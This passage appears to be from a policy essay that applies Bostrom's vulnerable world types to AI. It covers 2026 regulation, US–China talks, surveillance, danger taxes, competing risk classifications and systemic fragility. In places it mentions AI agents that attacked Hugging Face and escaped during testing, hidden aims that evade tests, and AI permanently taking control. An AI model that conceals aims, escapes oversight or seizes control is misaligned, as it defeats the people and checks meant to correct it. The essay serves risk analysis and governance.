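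Type-2a calls for global governance. In "safe first strike", a strong enough world authority could order every state to give up its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to make sure nobody rebuilt them. The AI equivalent would be a verified limit on the systems that states and companies may build. Inspectors might monitor computing power, since training a leading model takes many advanced chips. However, they could easily miss a better algorithm.

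A Type-2b vulnerability requires rules on ordinary behaviour, but the police do not have to stop every harmful act in advance. For example, greenhouse gases accumulate slowly, so a government can fine polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Getting enough states to adopt the rules is harder, because each would like the others to bear the cost. For AI, the rules might include taxes on harmful automation or legal liability for the damage it does.

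Some dangers need both policing and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every country would have to prevent it. Bostrom compares a country that refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. The same problem would arise if one country allowed anyone to download an AI model that made such an attack easy.

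### Why not stop inventing?

Bostrom thinks giving up technology altogether is hopeless. Because he defines technology so broadly, nearly all inventive activity in the world would have to stop. Even if that were possible, he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom favours giving up particular lines of research, such as laser enrichment of uranium, which might make nuclear energy slightly cheaper but would also make bomb material easier to produce. This is part of the differential technological development he recommends. In AI, it could mean holding back tools that help novices design pathogens while putting more money into outbreak monitoring and better ways to detect hidden aims in AI systems.

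Researchers often object that somebody else will make the discovery anyway. Bostrom replies that if their work had no effect on when the discovery came, it would be a waste of time and they should stop for that reason. Even a short delay can matter. If a technology carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster each month until a defence is ready, and the defence will take two years, the total risk is 38 per cent. Holding the technology back for six months while work on the defence continues lowers the risk to 30 per cent.

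### The rules at the end of 2026

The laws that apply to frontier developers mainly require caution and openness. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies with the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can restrict a dangerous model or have it withdrawn. But the Act exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, so it does not cover much of what makes a first strike attractive.

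California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also covers risks from models that a company uses only internally. That matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither state requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

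The American government has relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

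- monitoring of its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended behaviour, such as hacking
- an internal team to check that the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee to oversee the process and make sure that the company fixes any problems

In December the companies agreed to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. But they have no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company that chooses its own auditor could choose a lenient one.

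The accord might slightly ease the race between the six companies, since each can expect the others to spend time on similar checks. But the accord is not a law, so this depends on the companies trusting each other. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes that the accord's measures could later become part of a law.

### What the United States and China have agreed

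Agreements between rival states are much weaker. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese officials at talks in Switzerland in 2024 dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Even so, the two governments agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

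Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model helped revive the talks in 2026. In September the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence", which is now the White House's term for AI in general, while the Chinese statement uses "AI".

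US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

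An incident channel between the US and China could keep either government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. But Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to share.

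Human involvement in military decisions would guard against a machine starting a war by itself. It would do less to reduce the incentive for a first strike, because a human leader could still order one after AI had found the enemy's submarines. Nothing announced so far limits how powerful an AI system either country may build. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel, according to VOA, that September's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

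The table lists the main remedies and rules for each type of vulnerability. The AI risks in it are the leading candidates from the earlier sections, and not everyone accepts these classifications.

| | Type-0 | Type-1 | Type-2a | Type-2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | A hidden flaw in a system that passed its tests | Misuse by terrorists or cults | Races and first strikes | Gradual loss of human influence |
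| Remedy | More caution | Preventive policing | Global governance | Enforceable rules that enough states adopt |
| AI measures | Testing before release, outside audits | Customer checks, DNA-synthesis screening | Monitoring of computing power, verified limits between states | Taxes, liability |
| Main rules and agreements | EU AI Act, SB 53, RAISE Act from January 2027, White House accord | The same laws and accord where they cover misuse, American rules on synthetic DNA | US–China dialogue, incident channel, 2024 agreement on nuclear command | No major rule aimed at the combined effect |
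| Gap | Tests can miss hidden aims | Unscreened suppliers and downloadable models | No limits on development and no inspections | Nobody is responsible for the total |

### The cost of a wrong classification

If misalignment is a Type-0 vulnerability, more testing by one developer can help a lot, but it does little if rivals launch anyway. Suppose that each new system has a 20 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, independently of the others, and that an extra year of testing halves this. A developer with no rivals can cut the risk of disaster from 20 per cent to 10. If five developers all launch without the extra testing, the risk is 67 per cent. If one of them does the testing, it falls only to 63 per cent.

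If all five companies do the extra tests, the risk falls to 41 per cent. This is a much bigger improvement, so a voluntary pause by one company is worth far more if others follow. But the risk is still far too high. An agreement that only made everyone use today's tests would solve the coordination problem but leave most of the danger.

Governments could also make the opposite mistake and treat a hidden flaw as if it were only a race. They might negotiate a ten-year halt but spend nothing on better tests. If nobody learned how to find the flaw during the halt, the five launches would be as dangerous afterward as before.

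Confusing Type-1 with Type-2b would be just as harmful. Fines after the fact suit a harm that builds up slowly, but they will not deter someone who releases a pathogen and does not care what happens to him. Police looking for would-be murderers will find nothing suspicious about managers who legally replace their staff with AI.

Since the right classification is uncertain, it makes sense to start with measures that help with more than one type of vulnerability. Outside auditors can look for hidden flaws and reassure rivals that a company is keeping its promises. Monitoring large data centres could help verify compliance with a treaty and reveal whether a private group was secretly training a dangerous model. Neither measure would do much about the gradual loss of human influence, which can happen through open and legal uses of AI.

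### Where the remedies conflict

Keeping the most capable AI in few hands lowers the risk of Type-1 misuse, because fewer people can attempt it. But it may raise the Type-2a risk, because those who have the AI gain power over those who do not. A state without access has more reason to fear domination and therefore to attack its rival's AI project. On the other hand, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race between two developers is usually safer than one between five. Restriction is therefore most promising if the few with access include every state that might go to war over losing it.

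American policy towards China shows how hard this is to arrange. Days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the United States stepped up its efforts to restrict China's access to AI technology, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The restrictions may slow China down, but they also strengthen China's suspicion that American talk of safety is a way to stay ahead.

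The two governments can agree more easily to keep AI away from third parties. In May, Bessent said they would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Neither government has to see this Type-1 remedy as a defeat, but it would do little to stop them from racing each other.

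Surveillance presents a similar trade-off. A government that watches its people closely can stop more terrorists, but Bostrom warns that this may worsen conflict between states. The bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their citizens. Surveillance could also make arms treaties easier to verify, but Bostrom finds it at least as plausible that the overall effect would be harmful, unless states also had a reliable way to settle their disputes. A government that monitors its AI laboratories can show a rival that it is respecting a limit if it shares what it finds, but if it keeps the results to itself, the rival may suspect a secret project.

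Openness about incidents can reduce Type-0 risks but increase Type-1 risks. A detailed account of how AI agents escaped from a test lets other developers fix the same weakness, but attackers may also use it to learn how to exploit that weakness. Developers can reduce this conflict by reporting to a regulator immediately and publishing the details after the fix.

Bostrom also accepts that his two main remedies could leave civilization more vulnerable overall. For example, leaders with great surveillance powers might be more likely to make foolish decisions that lead to a Type-0 disaster. An AI project whose critics were afraid to speak could plausibly cause such a disaster.

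### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom's most notorious illustration of preventive policing is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device called a "freedom tag". Software sends anything suspicious to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how a government might use such a system.

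The system blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation requires them. Both software and people watch the officers for abuse. In another version, 100 randomly chosen citizens see an anonymous recording, which goes to the authorities only if at least ten of them think it deserves attention.

Bostrom estimates that a system of ubiquitous surveillance would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 8.2 billion people, that comes to about $1.15 trillion a year. He thinks the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

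The cost depends heavily on how often the software raises false alarms. If it flagged each person once a year and an officer spent ten minutes on each case, about 470,000 officers would have to work an eight-hour shift every day. If it flagged each person once a week, the number would be about 24 million.

The more serious objections are political, and Bostrom raises several himself. A despot could use the system to prevent a rebellion. An intolerant majority could force its views on everyone, and people who knew they were always being recorded might become timid and conventional. A world government would add a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, no other country would be left to show that a different way of life was better.

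Bostrom claims only that the possibility of a black ball is a reason in favour of such powers, and that this reason is stronger the more likely his hypothesis is. He does not claim that the benefits outweigh these dangers. Suppose universal surveillance would remove a 5 per cent chance of devastation but add a 10 per cent chance of lasting tyranny. It would be worthwhile only to someone who thought the devastation more than twice as bad as the tyranny.

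Bostrom objects to waiting until a black ball appears before building such a dangerous system, because building it would take many years and the warning might come only hours or days before it was needed. He considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but accepts that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", a tool any later government could switch on. He argues that a careful project in calm times might still be safer than a hasty one during a crisis.

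He also suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the system. If five bodies each had a 10 per cent chance of approving an abuse, there would be only a 0.001 per cent chance that all five would approve it. But if each had a 95 per cent chance of approving a justified search in time, all five would do so only 77 per cent of the time. The first figure also assumes that the bodies decide independently, so it would not hold if one ruler could put pressure on all of them at once.

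Preventing AI misuse may not require the Panopticon as long as companies can monitor requests to dangerous models rather than everything their users do. The case for mass surveillance becomes stronger if equally dangerous models can run on a home computer. Opponents of mass surveillance therefore have a reason to support limits on releasing such models, even though those limits also restrict freedom.

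### Nielsen's alternatives

Nielsen thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept Bostrom's proposal, and he suspects there are alternatives. But he also wants to know whether surveillance could be good for liberty, and his "provably beneficial surveillance" is meant to be. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

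He is encouraged that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about a typical citizen, yet he thinks companies such as Apple have done surprisingly little harm to individuals. He also points out that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or effective competition, and have rarely divided the work among people with different motives, so designers could improve on them in obvious ways. The messaging app Signal is his example of what can happen when the people in charge really put users first.

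The comparison is only partly reassuring, because Apple's customers can buy another phone and Apple cannot imprison them. Nielsen thinks it is an advantage that surveillance tends more naturally toward monopoly than computing does, since a good monopolist could protect everybody. But a monopolist would not face the competition that he hopes will prevent abuse.

Nielsen's other proposal, the "AI danger tax", is a response to markets providing too little safety. Everyone benefits when a company avoids a disaster, including people who paid nothing for the precautions. In such cases, economists often recommend a Pigouvian tax, such as a carbon tax, which charges producers for the harm they do to others. Nielsen suggests that AI companies could pay for harms such as misinformation, including harms from models they release for others to download. He concedes that the tax is complicated to calculate,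 because the same models may do a lot of good for people who never pay for them, and because future harms are harder to assess than present ones.

The calculation is especially hard for catastrophes. If devastation would cost about $500 trillion, the charge for a model that added a one-in-a-million chance of it should be $500 million, and the charge for one that added a one-in-100,000 chance should be $5 billion. Nobody can currently estimate such small risks well enough to tell these cases apart.

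Liability requires no advance estimate, because a court can wait to see what happens. But a company worth $1 trillion could pay only one five-hundredth of the damage from a $500 trillion disaster, even if the courts survived it, so the threat of a lawsuit would make the company consider only a tiny part of the risk. A tax paid in advance avoids this problem.

A tax fits Type-2b best, because it changes the incentives of many actors at once. If a firm would save 3 per cent of its revenue by replacing some of its workers with AI, a tax of a little more than 3 per cent would remove the incentive. The firm might then move to a country without the tax, so enough states would have to adopt it. The tax would be much less useful against a race between states, since nobody can collect it from them. Nielsen also expects small and perhaps anonymous groups to build harmful models without funding, and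 these groups would be very hard to tax.

Kulveit and colleagues' worry about governments funded by AI profits suggests another drawback of a danger tax. If the tax slowed automation without stopping it, the government might come to depend on the revenue, which would give it a financial interest in the activity the tax was supposed to discourage.

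## What the typology shows and hides about AI risk

Bostrom sorts dangers by whom society has to stop and why they act, so his types separate cases that people often describe with the same word. These differences affect which remedies work. A tax works on people who want money, and a treaty works on governments that fear each other, but neither restrains a cult that wants to kill everyone.

"Misuse" covers both a cult that uses AI to make a pathogen (Type-1) and a government that uses AI to disarm a rival it fears (Type-2a). "Accident" covers both a careful laboratory whose tests miss a flaw (Type-0) and a company that skips its tests to beat a competitor (Type-2a). Better tests would help the laboratory but not the company, which chose not to run the tests it already has.

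### Three explanations of one crash

Other researchers have classified AI risks differently, and a fatal crash involving a self-driving Uber car in early 2018 shows how much the choice of classification can matter. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, use the crash as an example of human error because the safety driver was not watching the road, but they also conclude that the car's AI needed to be better at recognizing pedestrians.

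But Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) report in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

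Turchin and Denkenberger think that most accidents have one main contributor and that prevention should concentrate on it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think people who divide AI risks into misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step before the harm. They add a "structural" perspective, which looks at the incentives and circumstances that made the harm likely. A risk is structural if changing one person's behaviour would hardly change it. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

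Bostrom's Type-2 vulnerabilities resemble Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risks, because both involve ordinary people responding to incentives. But Bostrom also separates cases with a few powerful actors from cases with many weak ones. Zwetsloot and Dafoe put a nuclear crisis and job losses from automation in the same category, though the two need different remedies.

Structural explanations can make it too easy to excuse people. In a comment on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says that "structural" suggests to him that nobody in particular was in the wrong. By contrast, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The Type-2a label could likewise make it too easy to excuse a company that launches an unsafe system for fear of a rival, even though the company chose to launch it.

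### An unsafe launch in five classifications

Suppose a company's engineers want six more months to test an AI system, but the company launches it now because a rival is about to launch. The system then escapes control. Two more classifications help describe this case.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks into malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs, which correspond to intentional, structural, accidental and internal causes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

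| Classification | Where the launch belongs | What this brings out |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's four types | Type-2a, if the company would have waited without a rival | A trusted agreement could have prevented it |
| Misuse, accident and structure | An accident with a structural cause | The pressure on the company matters as well as the fault in the system |
| Malicious use, race, organization and rogue AI | An AI race that leads to a rogue AI | The launch and the loss of control need separate remedies |
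| AI's power and whose agency causes the harm | People "rationally" taking a risk, or an interaction between agents | How advanced the AI is, and whether to regulate one company or all of them |
| The 24 rated risks | Competitive dynamics | How serious experts think it is compared with other risks |

Bostrom's typology has no clear place for a badly run laboratory, which Hendrycks and colleagues cover in their organizational category. They warn that an AI company could ignore its own staff's concerns, neglect safety research or let somebody steal a model, even if it had no rival and no wish to cause harm. Type-0 is the nearest fit, but it assumes normally responsible people. Better management might do more good in such a laboratory than a treaty or a new scientific test.

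Turchin and Denkenberger arrange risks by how powerful the AI is, which also shows when a danger might arise. They put terrorists' use of AI in biotechnology at the level of today's narrow systems, the early adoption of untested AI somewhat later, and an AI that rules the world at the most advanced level. Each later level leaves more time to prepare. Bostrom's Type-2a could apply to either of the last two risks, so the label alone does not show how soon the danger would come.

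In Saeri and colleagues' study, the experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest of any risk. They estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that it would cause a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030 if organizations and governments carried on as before. But a catastrophe in the study could mean as little as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Bostrom's threshold is about 1,200 times higher for deaths and, at roughly $500 trillion, 5,000 times higher for losses, so the 16.6 per cent estimate is for a much smaller disaster than a black ball would cause.

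When the experts assumed that people took pragmatic precautions, competitive dynamics was no longer among the five risks with more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. This suggests they think practical measures could ease the race somewhat, whereas Bostrom thinks a Type-2a vulnerability requires much stronger global governance.

The 24 categories of AI risk can overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI that helps to make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". This overlap makes the total risk hard to estimate. The experts thought each of the 24 risks had more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions. At exactly 5 per cent each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71 per cent if the risks were independent, but only 5 per cent if all 24 described the same event.

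### Losing control without devastation

Bostrom sets his threshold by deaths and lost GDP, so a loss of human control might not meet it. Suppose that AI systems gradually take over the economy, which grows tenfold while the share that people control falls to a tenth. People have as much as before and nobody has died, but they no longer decide much about the future. If the economy only doubled while their share fell to a tenth, people would control 80 per cent less than before, even though GDP had risen.

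Bostrom's wording leaves some room to count human loss of control to machines as devastation, because the term includes any destructive event "at least as bad as" the losses he names. But whether losing control is that bad depends on how much people value having it. Someone who found a comfortable life under machine control acceptable would not call it devastation.

Saeri and colleagues try to include such harms directly. Their scale puts worldwide democratic collapse, or a permanent slide into authoritarian rule, at the same level as a million deaths. They admit that the two may not be equally bad, and that lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

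Bostrom's existential-risk version of the hypothesis fits loss of control better. It concerns technology that by default leads to the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently ruins "our future potential for realizing value". The table applies both versions to four imaginary outcomes.

| Outcome | Civilizational devastation? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 2 billion people and civilization recovers | Yes | No |
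| AI takes control permanently while the economy grows | Only if losing control is bad enough | Yes, if it ruins the future |
| AI kills every human being and survives | Yes | Yes, unless the AI's future has enough value |
| A worldwide ban stops all new technology forever | Probably not | Yes, in Bostrom's view |

The third outcome, human extinction, might not meet the definition's first condition, because an AI built on Earth might itself count as Earth-originating intelligent life. Meeting the second condition would then depend on whether "our" potential includes what machines might achieve. Most people would call the death of everyone a catastrophe whatever the machines did next, but the definition does not quite guarantee that it would count as one.

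Changing the version also changes which AI risks matter most. Terrorism and nuclear war matter less if survivors could rebuild, while a permanent loss of control matters more.

In a note, Bostrom considers a "bleeding world hypothesis", according to which the world is already losing a great deal of value, for instance because people die of ageing. About 60 million people die each year, so ordinary deaths reach 1.2 billion, his threshold for civilizational devastation, in roughly 20 years. If advanced AI could prevent many of these deaths, delaying it would do great harm that the four types do not show. Turchin and Denkenberger have a related category for catastrophes that happen because there is no AI to prevent them. These are good reasons to count the harm from delay, but only to the extent that AI would provide the cures and protection.

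### Several types at once

Most of Bostrom's imaginary technologies threaten civilization in one main way, but a general-purpose AI model could have a hidden flaw, help a terrorist, give two states a reason to race and replace millions of workers, all at once. Removing one danger may therefore leave most of the risk. If each of the four types of vulnerability had an independent 5 per cent chance of leading to devastation, the total risk would be 18.5 per cent, and eliminating one type would reduce it only to 14.3 per cent.

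One type of vulnerability can also trigger another. Suppose terrorists use AI to shut down a country's power grid. The attack alone is far too small to devastate civilization, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could help attackers hide their identity, so the victim might retaliate against the wrong country. An attack with Type-1 motives would then have started a Type-2a conflict between states.

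Automation could make such a conflict very hard to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "flash war", in which each side's automated defences respond to the other's before people can intervene. They compare it to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped wipe out a trillion dollars of value in minutes. The market quickly recovered, but deaths in a war would be permanent. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that a computer's warning of American missiles was a false alarm, when an automated system might have launched a counterattack.

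A government that assessed each type separately could overlook this danger. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a major terrorist attack on the grid, and a 20 per cent chance that such an attack would start a devastating war. The chance of a devastating war starting this way is 2 per cent, even though the attack alone would be too small to count as civilizational devastation and neither state was planning a war. Halving either chance would halve that risk. A reliable way for rival governments to share information about AI incidents would therefore also give some protection against terrorists, because it could make an attack less likely to start a war.

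### Danger without a black ball

All four of Bostrom's types begin with a dangerous technology. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim (2020) proposes a fifth possibility, in which many white and gray balls together make civilization so fragile that it collapses. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

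Manheim's example is farming. A family farm once needed people to run it, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours when something went wrong. A modern farm may depend on satellites, computer chips and distant servers. If a system needs all N of its parts, and part i independently has a chance Fᵢ of failing, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N)

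If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a system that needs all three of its parts has a 3 per cent chance of failing, and one that needs all 50 has a 39 per cent chance. Real systems often have spare parts and substitutes, which lower the risk. But parts can fail together. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint got pigment from the same factory, which had shut down.

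For fragility to keep growing, Manheim assumes that:

- new technology continues to make at least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport, more efficient but less resilient
- economic growth does not produce so much spare wealth that resilience becomes easy to afford
- some weaknesses remain hard to find before they cause a failure

He accepts that his hypothesis is wrong if any of these is false. Even if they are all true, a complete collapse happens only if society cannot return to simpler systems, failures are rare enough for complexity to build up between them, and one failure spreads or strikes many systems at once.

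The second condition is surprising because it means modest safety improvements can make the eventual disaster worse. If small failures become rarer, people may build larger and more closely connected systems before anything prompts them to stop. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar argument about AI safety. Both arguments have the same weakness, because a safety improvement can also reveal faults and lead people to choose a safer design.

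Manheim says little about AI, but AI could support or undermine his assumptions. If many hospitals, banks and power companies relied on the same AI model, one fault could disrupt them all, and staff might no longer know how to do the work by hand. AI might also find hidden weaknesses with little effort, which would undermine his third assumption. Manheim also notes that computer networks are quite resilient because engineers designed them to be.

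Fragility looks partly like a Type-2b vulnerability. Manheim compares it to climate change, because each firm saves money by relying on an efficient supplier and leaves others to bear much of the damage if the whole system fails. But the firm's choice may do no damage until something else fails, so someone looking for a harmful act, as they would with pollution, could miss the danger.

Manheim therefore argues that policing and changes in people's motives would not reduce the risk, although global governance and limits on technology might. That is slightly too strong, since stopping terrorists would prevent some of the shocks that could set off a collapse, though a storm or a software fault could also set one off. He recommends more research into technologies that make society resilient, and more attention to how each new system might fail. For AI, that could mean using models from several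 suppliers and making sure that a hospital can still treat its patients when all the models stop working.
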